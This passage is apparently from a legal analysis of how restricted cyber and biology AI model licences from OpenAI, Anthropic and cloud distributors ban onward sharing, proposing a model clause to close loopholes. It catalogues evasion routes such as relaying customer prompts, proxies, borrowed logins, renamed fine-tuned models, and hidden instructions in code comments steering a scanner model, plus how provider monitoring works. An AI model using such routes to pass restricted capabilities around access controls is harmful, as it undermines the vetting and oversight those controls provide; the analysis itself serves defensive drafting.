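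#### Affiliates

An affiliate is a company that controls the licensee, is controlled by it, or has the same parent. The Services Agreement allows affiliates to use the customer's account, in the same workspace and under the same organisation ID, and makes the customer liable for whatever they do. If the testing firm belongs to a group of forty companies, approving the firm could appear to give all forty access to the model. The addendum refers to the firm's "own personnel", which suggests that the other companies' staff are excluded. But it doesn't define "third parties", and the firm could argue that a sister company isn't one.

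The safer default is to exclude affiliates and list any exceptions, because the licensor has vetted only one company, and a sister company may be in another country with different managers. But many groups employ their whole security team in one company, and that team protects all the others. If that company is the licensee, the team members are its own personnel, but they also defend systems that belong to affiliates. The licence should expressly allow them to use the model for that work, since this doesn't give anyone else access to it.

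#### Owners

A parent company can use a restricted model without a login by ordering its subsidiary to use it. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would not serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. A percentage test is easy to apply, but it misses an owner who controls the board with 30% of the shares, so a licence should also refer to control.

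Ownership can also change after the vetting. The Services Agreement lets either party transfer the contract, on thirty days' written notice, to a company that takes over substantially all of its business. If a buyer acquires the licensee's shares instead, the contract isn't transferred, because the licensee is still the same legal entity. OpenAI then relies on section 1 of the addendum, which requires the licensee to report material changes to the information in its application. This covers a sale only if the application asked about ownership, so a separate duty to report a change of control is more reliable.

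### Why the addendum has two bans

Section 4 of the addendum defines "Approved Access Credentials" as the organisation ID, API keys and specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. It makes the licensee responsible for everything done through them, even if the licensee doesn't know who used them. It forbids the licensee to make the credentials available to third parties. It separately forbids the licensee to share "access to the capabilities" with third parties, or sell it to them, without OpenAI's written consent.

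The second ban is necessary because the base contract, the Services Agreement, expressly allows an ordinary API customer to build OpenAI's models into its own applications and offer those to end users. The customer may not resell its account, share one login among several users, or sell or transfer API keys. But it can put a chat window on its website and let strangers question the model, as long as the key stays on its own server. If the addendum had banned only the sharing of credentials, the testing firm could have offered the bank the same chat window with a cyber model behind it.

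A ban on sharing capabilities would also leave gaps on its own. Suppose the firm gives its key to an outside IT company that maintains its servers and has no interest in the model. Nobody has used the capability yet, but the key is now on a network that OpenAI has never checked. The credentials ban applies as soon as the firm hands over the key, and OpenAI doesn't have to prove what anyone asked the model. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, expressly barred customers from giving account credentials to third parties. The May 2025 agreement dropped those words and kept only the narrower rules on shared logins and transferred keys, so the addendum restores the earlier protection.

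The definition of credentials could be tighter. It covers credentials "approved by OpenAI", but licensees don't currently need approval for each key. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, as it stood on 30 November 2026, access is tied to the project, and users work with a key from any project with Daybreak enabled. A firm that created a new key and lent it out could argue that OpenAI had never approved that key. A customer on Bedrock may be signing in with Amazon credentials, which the definition doesn't mention. Defining credentials as any means of reaching the restricted model avoids both problems.

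#### Services, relays and results

Neither ban mentions outputs, which the Services Agreement assigns to the customer, so a finished test report is probably not "access to the capabilities". The case is harder if a bank emails the firm fifty questions a day and one of the firm's testers pastes them into the model and sends back the answers. The bank then has most of what a login would give it, though nobody has shared a credential or set up a proxy server. To catch this, the clause must cover who instructs the model as well as who is logged in.

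Under the onboarding guide, the firm can't use its ordinary Daybreak access for a paid test of the bank's systems, even with the bank's permission. The guide limits Daybreak to "your own authorized team's work" and excludes security services offered to outsiders. The addendum is less strict. It permits "real-world security testing" by the firm's own personnel, which seems to include a test the bank has ordered.

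But the definition is in a help page. The addendum incorporates OpenAI's usage policies and its Cyber Abuse Policy, and doesn't mention the onboarding guide. OpenAI could cut off a firm that ignored the guide, since section 5 of the addendum allows it to take any action it considers necessary for safety, but proving a breach of contract would be harder. A licensor that cares about the difference between internal and external use should define both in the licence itself.

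### Whether consent can lift the ban

In the English text, the phrase "express prior written consent" comes at the end of the ban on sharing capabilities, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's consent also applies to credentials. American courts often apply a trailing phrase only to the item just before it, but they sometimes apply it to a whole list if the items have the same structure. The Japanese translation that OpenAI published on 29 August 2026 puts the consent wording before both bans, so it applies to each. Neither version contains a term specifying which language prevails.

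This makes little practical difference, because OpenAI could agree in writing to waive either ban. It matters more for a licensee that receives a loosely worded permission. If OpenAI writes that the firm "may offer the service to the bank", the firm might assume that it can give the bank an account, but on the narrower English reading, the consent wording doesn't extend to accounts. Putting the exception in its own sentence and naming the bans it can lift would fix this.

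The usual route to consent appears to be the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, through which OpenAI offered two kinds of partnership on 10 August 2026. A security company could embed approved capabilities in a product with bounded workflows and curated outputs, or it could run a managed service in which its own trained staff stay "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the outcome. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the underlying models stays with the partner and doesn't transfer to the customer. So even a licensee with consent can usually pass on only the results, or a narrow function inside a product.

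A well-drafted consent names the recipient, the purpose and the date it ends. It should also identify who can give it. Otherwise, an email from an account manager may count as the licensor's written consent. Under the Services Agreement, waiving one default doesn't waive later ones, which helps OpenAI if it has previously overlooked a shared login.

### The stricter terms for government work

The addendum has extra terms for licensees that OpenAI approves for Government Trusted Access for Cyber. These licensees may use the access only for defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. They may not use it for commercial product development or general corporate security. The general terms use only the word "share" for onward sharing, while the extra terms specifically exclude resale, proxying, embedding,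 customer-facing product traffic and downstream use by third parties.

Naming them is useful because each offers a licensee an excuse. A proxy operator can claim it shares only its own software, and a company that embeds the model can claim it sells a scanner. The government list removes both excuses and has no exception for consent. Under the general terms of the August addendum, commercial licensees face only the broader ban on sharing capabilities.

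The government scheme expressly allows contractors, including defence companies, integrators, security vendors and other non-government bodies, to use the access, but only to support the approved government scope. A contractor could use it to protect an agency's network, but not to protect its own office systems. The terms do not specify whether the contractor works through the agency's account or needs its own. Because they reserve the access for "approved users", a contractor should assume that each of its people needs approval, and should get written confirmation.

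#### After the move to Daybreak

OpenAI's help pages extend much the same list to commercial customers. OpenAI included this in its June 2026 guidance and kept it in the version of 21 November, despite the change of name.

It is unclear whether the addendum did. OpenAI has since renamed the form *Request Daybreak Access*, and its opening page showed no legal terms on 28 November. An applicant shouldn't assume that the August wording still applies, and should save a copy of the terms shown on the day it accepts them. That copy may later be the best evidence of what the firm agreed to.

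### What the licensee must report, and how fast

OpenAI's ordinary customers must report "promptly" if they become aware of unauthorised access. Under the cyber addendum, the licensee must notify OpenAI "immediately" if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised access to or use of the credentials, including use for a purpose that OpenAI hasn't approved. A firm that learns a tester has run a private job on its login must therefore report it, even though no outsider was involved.

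"Immediately" sounds strict but is hard to apply. If the firm notices an odd login on Friday evening, spends the weekend checking whether it was an employee on holiday, and writes to OpenAI on Monday, a lawyer could argue either that it met the requirement or that it didn't. A deadline in hours or days would remove the ambiguity.

The addendum for OpenAI's biology programme, as published on 1 September 2026, requires the licensee to give notice within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or compromise, or of any violation of the terms. It is unclear when the 24 hours begin. Read literally, they run from the unauthorised access itself, so a laboratory that discovers a week-old leak is already six days late. Counting from when the licensee learns of the problem, or has reason to suspect it, would be fairer and no less safe.

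Both addenda also leave open whose knowledge counts. If a junior researcher sees a colleague share a password and tells nobody, it is unclear whether the laboratory "knows". A licence can specify that the knowledge of any authorised user or manager counts. It should exclude the knowledge of the person who broke the rule, because otherwise the licensee is in default as soon as a dishonest employee acts.

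#### The biology addendum's internal controls

The biology addendum also covers the licensee's own staff, who are the people most likely to leak access. It refers to misconduct policies with reporting channels and basic controls on insider risk, such as periodic access reviews, separation of duties and, where appropriate, background checks. A named person has to watch for insider threats and oversee how the organisation uses the programme. These controls make the reporting duty more realistic because they help the licensee notice what it has to report.

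Two features of the biology addendum look like mistakes at first. The indemnity, a promise to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, applies to misuse of "the Approved Access Credentials", but the body of the addendum never defines that term. The addendum takes undefined terms from the main contract, but the May 2025 Services Agreement doesn't define it either. The body also doesn't expressly ban sharing access, though it limits use to the research in the approved application.

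The section on warranties asks applicants to tick statements on the form, and its printed text then starts in the middle of a sentence. The missing words are probably in the tick boxes and may include both the definition and the ban, so it would be premature to call either one a gap. OpenAI had the same text with the same break on 27 June, so the layout isn't new. An applicant should open the live form and read every box before accepting. If the definition isn't there, the firm should ask for one, since it is promising to pay for the misuse of something the contract hasn't identified.

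### What survives when the licence ends

Once the key stops working, a ban on sharing it loses most of its purpose, but the licensee may still have outputs, technical documents and knowledge of incidents it hasn't reported. The licence has to state which duties continue after access ends, but the cyber addendum has no term on this.

The Services Agreement of May 2025 lists the sections that survive termination, including those on intellectual property, indemnities, limits on liability and miscellaneous terms. The list leaves out section 3, which contains the rules on credentials and the ban on training competing models with outputs, and section 7, on confidentiality. OpenAI can still sue over a breach that happened before the agreement ended, because the agreement preserves accrued rights. It is less certain that OpenAI could sue over a disclosure made a month later. A court could decide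 that confidentiality is meant to outlast the contract, but its omission from the list makes this harder to argue.

The older *Business Terms* handled it better, because they preserved every provision that was by its nature intended to survive, and gave confidentiality as an example. Such general wording invites disputes over borderline provisions, so it is best to name the important duties first and then add the general wording. The firm should have to disable its remaining credentials, keep restricted material confidential, and report any earlier breach it discovers later. Letting the duty of confidence lapse would also weaken any trade secret claim.

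### Anthropic's separate programme terms

Anthropic puts much less in its public contract. Section G of its *Service Specific Terms* (copy of 7 November 2026) covers every trusted access and verification programme in three sentences. Anthropic may offer such programmes, the customer must accept any additional terms before getting access, and Anthropic may suspend or end a programme with whatever notice those terms provide. Section G doesn't define the licensee or ban onward sharing. Anthropic leaves both to the programmes, whose rules on serving customers depend on the tier.

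This lets Anthropic write one set of terms for penetration testers and another for biologists, and revise either without reopening its contract with every business customer. But nobody can judge the restriction in advance from section G alone, because it doesn't set out what a participant may pass on. Section G also refers to additional terms "if any", so a programme could in principle have none, and a licensee would then have only the general contract to go by.

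Licence terms can also leave it unclear which document prevails in a conflict. The *Service Specific Terms* override Anthropic's main agreement where the two conflict, but section G has no rule for a conflict between programme terms and all the other terms. Similarly, OpenAI's cyber addendum expressly overrides the Services Agreement on indemnity and liability, but not on the right to build applications. Courts usually prefer the more specific term, which would favour the addendum, but one sentence stating which document prevails would remove the need to rely on that.

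### A model clause

The clause below is a starting point for API access and needs checking against the governing law and the base contract. "Access" means use of the restricted model under the licence. Square brackets mark details for the parties to fill in.

| Clause | Loophole that the wording closes |
|---|---|
| 1. The Licensor grants the Access to the Licensee alone, provided that the Licensee complies with this clause. | "Provided that" makes compliance a condition, which preserves a copyright claim over anything supplied that copyright protects. |
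| 2. "Licensee" means the legal entity named in the application, and not its affiliates, owners or customers. | A sister company can't rely on a general right to use the Licensee's account. |
| 3. Only Permitted Users may use the Access. A Permitted User is an individual whom the Licensor has approved by name, who works under the Licensee's direction as an employee or contractor, and who needs the Access for the Approved Work. | "Individual" keeps out a contractor's whole company. "By name" rules out a shared team account. |
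| 4. "Approved Work" means the work described in Schedule 1. It includes services for a customer only if Schedule 1 names that customer. | The Licensee can't treat paid work for outsiders as its own internal security. |
| 5. The Licensee must not let anyone else hold or use any key, account, token or other means of reaching the Access. | "Hold" covers a key that nobody has used yet. "Other means" covers new keys and cloud logins. |
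| 6. The Licensee must not let anyone else instruct or run the restricted model, whether through resale, a proxy, a product or staff who relay requests, and whether or not anyone pays. | The Licensee can't keep the key and pass on the capability. "Run" covers a scanner whose user presses one button and types nothing. |
| 7. The Licensee may give others the results of Approved Work after a Permitted User has reviewed them, subject to Clause [X] on findings and data. | Without this, delivering an ordinary report might be a breach. "Reviewed" prevents an automatic feed of raw responses. |
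| 8. Only a document signed by [named officer] of the Licensor, which names the recipient, the purpose and an end date, can permit what lines 5 and 6 forbid. | A sales email, or the Licensor's silence about earlier sharing, doesn't count as consent. |
| 9. The Licensee must report any known or suspected breach to [24-hour contact] within 24 hours of when a Permitted User or manager, other than the person responsible, first knows of it or has reason to suspect it. | The Licensee can't wait for its investigation to finish, or claim that the news never reached its lawyers. |
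| 10. The Licensee must give [30] days' notice of any change in who controls it. The Access stops on the date of the change unless the Licensor agrees in writing to continue it. | An organisation that would fail the vetting can't get access by buying one that passed. |
| 11. When the licence ends, the Licensee must disable every means of access. Its duties to keep restricted material confidential and to report earlier breaches continue. | The Licensee can't publish what it kept, or stay quiet about a leak discovered after the end date. |
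| 12. This clause overrides every other term between the parties, except Clause [Y] on disclosure that the law compels. | The Licensee can't rely on a general right to build applications for its customers. |

A licensee is likely to object most to lines 3 and 10. A bank with two hundred analysts won't want to wait for approval whenever someone joins, and could reasonably ask to add employees itself, up to a fixed number, if it sends the licensor an updated list. A listed company may be unable to reveal a takeover thirty days ahead, so it could offer notice on the day of the public announcement. The licensor loses little by agreeing to that, because line 10 still stops the access on the day control changes.

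## Applying the restriction to API access

A no-sharing term can cover a model that the licensee reaches over a network. It works better there than for anything the licensee can copy, because the licensor can usually monitor the traffic and cut off access. But the licensor can't see who is sending the requests. If one of the bank's analysts uses a tester's login at the tester's desk, the requests look like the tester's own.

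A licensor can partly make up for this by defining which work for customers counts as onward sharing, and by requiring account controls that make access harder to lend. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the most detailed public example of both. Anthropic updated the program's rules in October 2026, and this section describes them as of 2 December.

### When serving a customer becomes onward sharing

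Every tier covers internal use by default. Besides work on the firm's own systems, Anthropic includes bug bounty research, where people look for flaws in another company's systems in return for a reward, as long as they do it independently and not for a client. The firm's testers can therefore look for flaws in the bank's website through a public bounty scheme, but if the bank hires them to do so, the work is external use and needs a separate approval.

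| Type of use | What the customer gets | Status on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, because there is no customer | Every approved tier covers it |
| Managed service | Finished work that the licensee's staff have reviewed. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | A defensive tool. The customer can't direct the model or see its raw output. | Open to applications for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
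| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one where customers type their own prompts | Not yet available |

The firm's paid test of the bank's systems is a managed service. To offer it, the firm first needs approval for internal use. It then registers the service, names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and also accepts the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic requires a new approval for each service or product but doesn't mention one for each client, so the firm can presumably take on a second bank without applying again. If the firm serves customers without having any approval to do so, Anthropic can remove it from the programme, even if the work was harmless.

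The definition of a managed service also excludes simply relaying the bank's questions to the model, because the bank would then see raw output. It is less clear whether the definition covers a tester who rewrites each answer first, because fifty edited replies a day are not obviously "finished deliverables".

Constrained products are harder to judge. A bank that only submits its code to a scanner and receives patches may still be able to direct the model, because a language model may follow instructions hidden in a code comment. Whether customers can do this depends on how well the firm built the scanner, which the licensor would have to test. Limiting these products to the defensive tier reduces what a customer could gain from hidden instructions. It also means that a tool that writes exploits for clients at the press of a button can't currently get approval.

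The same problem arises when a customer is the licensee. If the bank joined the programme and hired outside testers, it might want to give them seats on its own account. Anthropic says the testing firm should apply to the programme instead.

#### OpenAI's stricter starting point

OpenAI's ordinary programme is for internal use only and doesn't divide customer work into categories. In June 2026 its guidance mentioned no route for serving customers, but by 21 November OpenAI was directing firms with external work to its partner programme.

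OpenAI's partner programme permits much the same work as Anthropic's managed services and constrained products. In December, the examples in its *Daybreak Defense Network* included Elastic, which builds the cyber models into its security software, and SentinelOne, whose experts use them to analyse code and malware as a service for clients.

The two companies now differ more in how a firm gets permission, and Anthropic's route is clearer for a small business such as a ten-person testing firm. Anthropic lets any approved organisation register a service through its portal, and aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI asks companies to submit an interest form, contacts those whose plans fit, and warns that applying does not guarantee a place or a timetable. CyberScoop reported in August that OpenAI's programme had 16 major security providers, including IBM, Accenture, KPMG and CrowdStrike.

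These approvals are separate from a general commercial partnership. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, joining the network gives a company no right to use, resell or sublicense Anthropic's services. The firm may be able to display Anthropic's logo without having permission to run Mythos for the bank.

### Account controls that support the rule

#### Separate workspaces

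A workspace is a compartment within a customer's account, with its own users and settings. In the Claude Console, where customers manage API access, an administrator can turn on the programme for particular workspaces, but not for the default one. If the firm also runs a Claude chatbot for its clients, it can keep the chatbot in a workspace with the usual safeguards. Anthropic's Team plan doesn't allow this separation, because access applies to every user. A firm on that plan shouldn't serve customers from the approved account until Anthropic has approved the service.

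OpenAI has moved towards the same arrangement. In June it wanted licensees to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November it allowed an organisation with customer-facing traffic to enable Daybreak for selected internal projects and users. This is more convenient, but an administrator who enables Daybreak for the wrong project could leave a public product with reduced safeguards. OpenAI lowers that risk by leaving Daybreak off until an administrator enables it. Newer models such as GPT-6.1 Terra also keep their standard safeguards unless the licensee selects Daybreak in the individual request.

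#### Named users and seat limits

Anthropic caps the number of users per organisation in two tiers, Red Team Access (75) and Specialized Access (25), and lets organisations in those tiers add only members of the team named in their application. Defense Access has no default limit for organisations. A cap doesn't help detect borrowed logins, but it limits how many people a careless licensee can let in, and a firm that needs most of its seats for its own testers has few left to share.

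Suppose the firm has 60 testers in its Red Team workspace and 20 organisation administrators who do no testing. Anthropic counts every administrator as a seat, so the firm is using 80 seats against a limit of 75. Every workspace loses its programme access until the firm is back within the limit, so all 60 testers are cut off.

The firm can remove administrator rights from five people or take five testers out of the workspace. It could have avoided the problem by applying from a separate Claude organisation with only two administrators, which would have used 62 seats. A firm has to choose which organisation to use before it applies, because approval for one doesn't carry over to another.

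Counting administrators makes sense because they can presumably give themselves access whenever they like. Cutting off everyone is harder to defend, because a licensor could enforce the same limit by refusing the 76th seat, which would not interrupt a test in progress.

#### Keys and logins

For Defense Access, the Console accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, so a key that the firm emails to the bank stops working within a week. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing API keys in that tier. The two higher tiers already require organisations to disable API keys in the Console, although applicants must still attest that they replace their keys every seven days.

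Anthropic recommends replacing keys with workload identity federation. A program proves which company system it is running on and receives a temporary token, so an outsider who copies the token has little time to use it. But this doesn't stop a firm from deliberately sharing its access, because the firm can forward the bank's requests through its own approved server and get a new token whenever it needs one.

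Stronger logins also make casual lending harder. The higher tiers require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which usually means a physical security key or a passkey, and Defense Access will require it from 15 December. A tester can't lend such a login by reading out a code over the phone. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical key and doesn't accept a synced passkey. It also checks that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber come from an approved network address. That would stop the bank from using a borrowed API key on its own network, but not from sending requests through the firm's network.

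Anthropic's higher tiers also require company email accounts, company-controlled devices and background checks. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so the controls depend partly on the applicants' word. If the firm gave a bank analyst a laptop and an email address and listed him as a tester, he could pass most of the technical checks. Only the licence's definition of a permitted user would make his access a breach.

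### What monitoring can detect

Anthropic's monitoring depends on keeping the prompts and outputs of its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.2 among them from 9 November 2026. By default, the data is kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers the model.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, as it stood in October, automated systems scan the retained data, and by default no employee can open a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter. Anthropic keeps the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt.

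Shared access is also easier to spot over time. A single request about the bank's server doesn't show that a login is being shared, but activity on the same login in two cities at once would be a reason to ask. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) reports that some attempted misuse has involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

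Deliberate sharing is harder to detect than theft because the licensee can offer an innocent explanation. A testing firm works on different clients' systems every week, and a shared account would look much the same. The traffic may give Anthropic a reason to ask questions, but it would need the firm's own records to answer them. Those records should link each session to a tester, a client and an approved piece of work. The licence should require the firm to keep them for well over 30 days, because the licensor may have deleted its own copy before anyone complains.

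#### When the customer holds the logs

Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who object to Anthropic holding their data. These customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems scan it for misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic sends any alerts directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't have to review them.

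Alerting the customer works well for a stolen login, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It is much weaker against onward sharing, because the alert goes to the organisation that may have broken the rule. A manager who had shared access with the bank could close the alert. The licence could reduce this risk by requiring the customer to report any alert about shared or stolen credentials, with enough detail for the licensor to check how the customer resolved it.

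For now, Anthropic lets organisations with an exemption use its programme without data retention, but only internally. Constrained products must have retention on. This stricter rule is sensible because a product with outside customers is more likely to be used to pass on access.

### Access through cloud providers and other platforms

Many licensees reach a model through Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a product built on Claude. The route determines whether the licensee has still promised the licensor not to share the access, and whether the licensor can still see the traffic. This table shows how the routes differ in Anthropic's programme.

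| Route | Tiers available on 2 December 2026 | Who holds or processes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, directly from Anthropic | All | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | All | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | All, but for now only for organisations with a retention exemption | Retained data stays in AWS |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | All | Retained data stays in Google Cloud, with sharing to Anthropic turned on |
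| Microsoft Foundry | All | Anthropic, which runs the model, according to Tech Monitor |

#### Amazon Bedrock

The June 2026 version of AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models on Bedrock. The customer agrees directly with Anthropic not to resell the service without approval, and is responsible for everything done under its account. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the resale ban.

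Anthropic has less control over monitoring on Bedrock. Under its *Service Specific Terms* of 7 November, Anthropic normally has no access to customers' prompts or outputs there, except with Covered Models. The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of safety alerts by default, but Bedrock doesn't yet support it, so Anthropic currently admits only Bedrock customers that already have a retention exemption. It therefore monitors these customers least, which is reasonable only if it has stronger grounds to trust them.

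#### Google Cloud and resellers

A Google Cloud customer using Claude must accept Anthropic's commercial terms and, for each project, Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 30 July 2026. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. In August Google's documentation still described the Cyber Verification Program as unsupported on its cloud, but by December Anthropic listed every tier as available there, so older copies of the documentation may be out of date.

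When a company buys Google Cloud through a reseller and has no standard agreement with Google, Google requires the reseller to impose equivalent duties on the company and to let Google enforce them directly. This is a good solution to the problem of privity, but the duties it passes on concern data storage and safety review. The addendum itself doesn't ban onward sharing, and the right to enforce it belongs to Google and its affiliates. If Anthropic relied on this document alone, its no-sharing rule wouldn't bind the reseller's customer.

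Anthropic avoids that gap by having applicants go through its own portal, whichever company bills them. A user of a third-party platform gets an enrolment link from the platform, then applies to Anthropic for Defense Access or Red Team Access. The programme terms are then part of a direct agreement with Anthropic, so they don't depend on every company in the chain copying them correctly. Other licensors would do well to follow this approach.

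#### How terms drop out

A developer's terms can stop applying to customers who use its model through another company's product. Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could once choose to use Claude under Anthropic's own commercial terms. Microsoft is withdrawing that option and has made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's terms now cover the customer's use, and one contract is simpler for the customer. This example involves ordinary Claude rather than a restricted programme, but a developer that supplied a restricted model in this way would have to rely on Microsoft to include and enforce a no-sharing rule.

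A distributor can instead give the developer a right to enforce its own terms. In its June 2026 terms for certain models it sells directly through Foundry, Microsoft named xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs as third-party beneficiaries, so each can enforce its own conditions against the customer. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, also requires customers to bind their end users to equally protective terms and cut off anyone who breaks them.

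Mistral has weaker protection in the same document. Customers may not distribute Mistral's models as a standalone product without its written consent, but the terms don't name Mistral as a beneficiary, so it might need Microsoft to enforce the ban. A licensor that supplies a restricted model through a distributor should insist on both the flow-down clause and the right to enforce it.

### What the controls cost licensees

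The firm's prompts may contain the bank's source code, a map of its network and unfixed flaws. With data retention, another company holds this material for at least a month, and the firm may need the bank's permission before it uses the model. Anthropic acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult, and it worked with more than 100 of them on the alternative. It doesn't charge for the alternative, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider.

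Small users get less of this relief. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention policy will continue to apply to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models, so an independent researcher can't keep logs in their own storage the way a large bank may be able to.

Small testing firms also find it harder to get Red Team Access. A one-person consultancy or a new company without a recognised credential would not qualify, however skilled its staff. Even a firm that qualifies has to pay for background checks, controlled devices and network restrictions, which are a much bigger burden for a small firm than a large one.

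Security companies face a further burden because their business is serving clients. Once the bank has approval, it can use the model on its own systems, but a firm that protects thirty banks needs a second approval before it can help any of them, so a delay for the firm also delays their protection. The firm can't edit or withdraw its application for the second approval after submitting it, and it has to apply again for each new service.

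Refusing to approve products with a prompt box is easy to justify, but long delays for managed services are harder to defend, because the client receives only a report that a vetted tester has checked. Anthropic's one-week target for approving managed services seems reasonable if the company can meet it. But its Red Team reviews are already taking longer than their two-week target, and a testing firm usually needs access to the Red Team tier first.

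## Applying the restriction to fine-tuning access and model weights

A licensee that can adapt a model may produce a new one that the licence doesn't mention. Suppose the testing firm trains Mythos 5.2 further on ten years of its own reports and calls the result "Terminal Tester". A ban on sharing "Mythos 5.2" doesn't clearly cover Terminal Tester, even if the new model can do nearly everything the original can.

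The licence terms needed for such a model depend on how the firm got it. The licensor may have fine-tuned it on its own servers, the firm may have received the weights, or someone may have trained a separate model on the restricted model's outputs.

| Arrangement | What the licensee holds | What a no-sharing term must name | What the licensor can still revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the licensor's servers | Its training examples, and a name by which it calls the tuned model | Every model tuned from the restricted one, whatever its name, and the people who may call it | All use of the tuned model |
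| Weights delivered to the licensee | A file that works without the licensor | The file, its copies and modified versions, and any service that lets others query it | The legal permission, and future updates |
| A model trained on outputs | A separate model that the licensor may never have seen | Training on outputs, passing outputs on for training, and any model that results | Only the supply of further outputs |

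### Fine-tuning on the licensor's servers

Customers currently have little chance to tune a restricted model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, the developer page for that model, lists fine-tuning as "Not supported", and AWS's *Daybreak Red* also lists it as unsupported for the version available to eligible customers on Bedrock. Under Section C of Anthropic's service-specific terms, the company "may offer" fine-tuning, but the section names no models, so a firm with access to Mythos can't infer that it may tune Mythos.

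OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning of its general models. According to its schedule as of 18 November 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option in May, those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it in July, and the remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Few models were available for fine-tuning even in May, when a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that the only options were versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

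A licence should still cover fine-tuning. OpenAI's schedule applies to the self-serve platform, so a government or a large company might negotiate different terms. A multi-year licence may also outlast the current limits.

#### A restricted capability under a new name

Developers themselves use fine-tuning to make restricted models. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI fine-tuned for defensive security work. GPT-5.4-Cyber needed its own access rules because it would carry out tasks that GPT-5.4 refused.

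A licensee's tuning can produce a model that needs the same restriction without anyone noticing. Tuning a restricted model on the firm's old reports may mainly teach it the firm's house style. The model can still write exploits, and the tuning may also have weakened its refusals. The firm could instead take a general model that anyone can use and train it on the restricted model's answers. The general model then gains some of the restricted ability but keeps a name that no licence mentions.

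The licence should define the restricted model by its origin. The definition could cover any model, under any name, made by further training the restricted model or by training on its outputs. The licensor can exempt a tuned model after testing it and finding that the dangerous capability is gone.

The cyber addendum that OpenAI used in August 2026 bans sharing "the capabilities provided under the Approved Access Credentials". It doesn't mention tuned models, but the ban doesn't depend on a model's name, so it would probably cover a tuned version that the firm calls with an approved key. The ban would be much less certain to apply if the firm could also call that version with a key outside the approved set.

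#### Who may call the tuned model

OpenAI tells business customers that custom models are "yours alone to use". ConductAtlas' *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention* summarises a similar promise, that OpenAI won't share a customer's tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models. These statements are promises about what OpenAI will do with the model, though a licensee could easily read them as a grant of ownership. They don't determine whom the customer may serve with it. An ordinary API customer can put a tuned model into an app and offer it to the public.

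The licence for a restricted model needs a separate rule about who may call a tuned version. A sensible default is to allow only people whom the licensor has approved for the original model. The firm may want a shorter list, because tuned models sometimes repeat their training examples. If those examples include a bank's test reports, a tester working for a rival bank shouldn't use the model.

Section C of Anthropic's terms also limits what the licensee can do with its training material. Anthropic treats the training examples as the customer's content, but it exempts tuning from its general ban on training only when the customer does it solely to use Anthropic's own tuning service. A firm that took Claude's answers to another company's tuning service couldn't rely on the exemption. Section C doesn't state who owns the tuned model, so a firm paying for months of preparation should settle that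 in the contract.

#### What the licensor can switch off

Tuned versions of OpenAI models stop working when the company shuts down the underlying model, so every model that customers tuned from GPT-4.1 is due to stop on 14 January 2027. OpenAI can withdraw restricted models at shorter notice than general ones. It usually gives at least six months' notice for a generally available model, but may give only about two weeks for a preview. On 5 November 2026 it announced that the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber would shut down on 1 February, less than three months later.

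The examples used to tune a model remain after the tuned model is shut down. The licensee still has its own copies, and ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI keeps tuning data until the customer deletes it. Some of those examples may be answers from a restricted model, so the duties at the end of the licence should cover the training files as well as the model.

### Weights that the licensee holds

A licensor that hands over model weights can't rely on being able to cut off access later, so it has to decide who may have them. It can restrict the weights to one organisation, or let licensees share them on condition that every recipient accepts the same terms.

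#### Keeping the file within one organisation

In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. It gives the weights only to researchers whose applications it approves. The terms allow only non-commercial use, and researchers may not share the weights outside their own organisation. They may publish predicted structures if they pass on notice of the terms, but nobody may use those structures to train a similar prediction model.

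These terms seem to protect a commercial interest at least as much as public safety, but the same structure would suit a hazardous model. The licensee keeps the file inside one organisation but can share the results under a flow-down clause. The hard part is deciding what counts as the organisation. A university may share buildings and staff with a hospital, host visiting researchers and own part of a start-up, so the licence should name the department and the computers that may hold the file.

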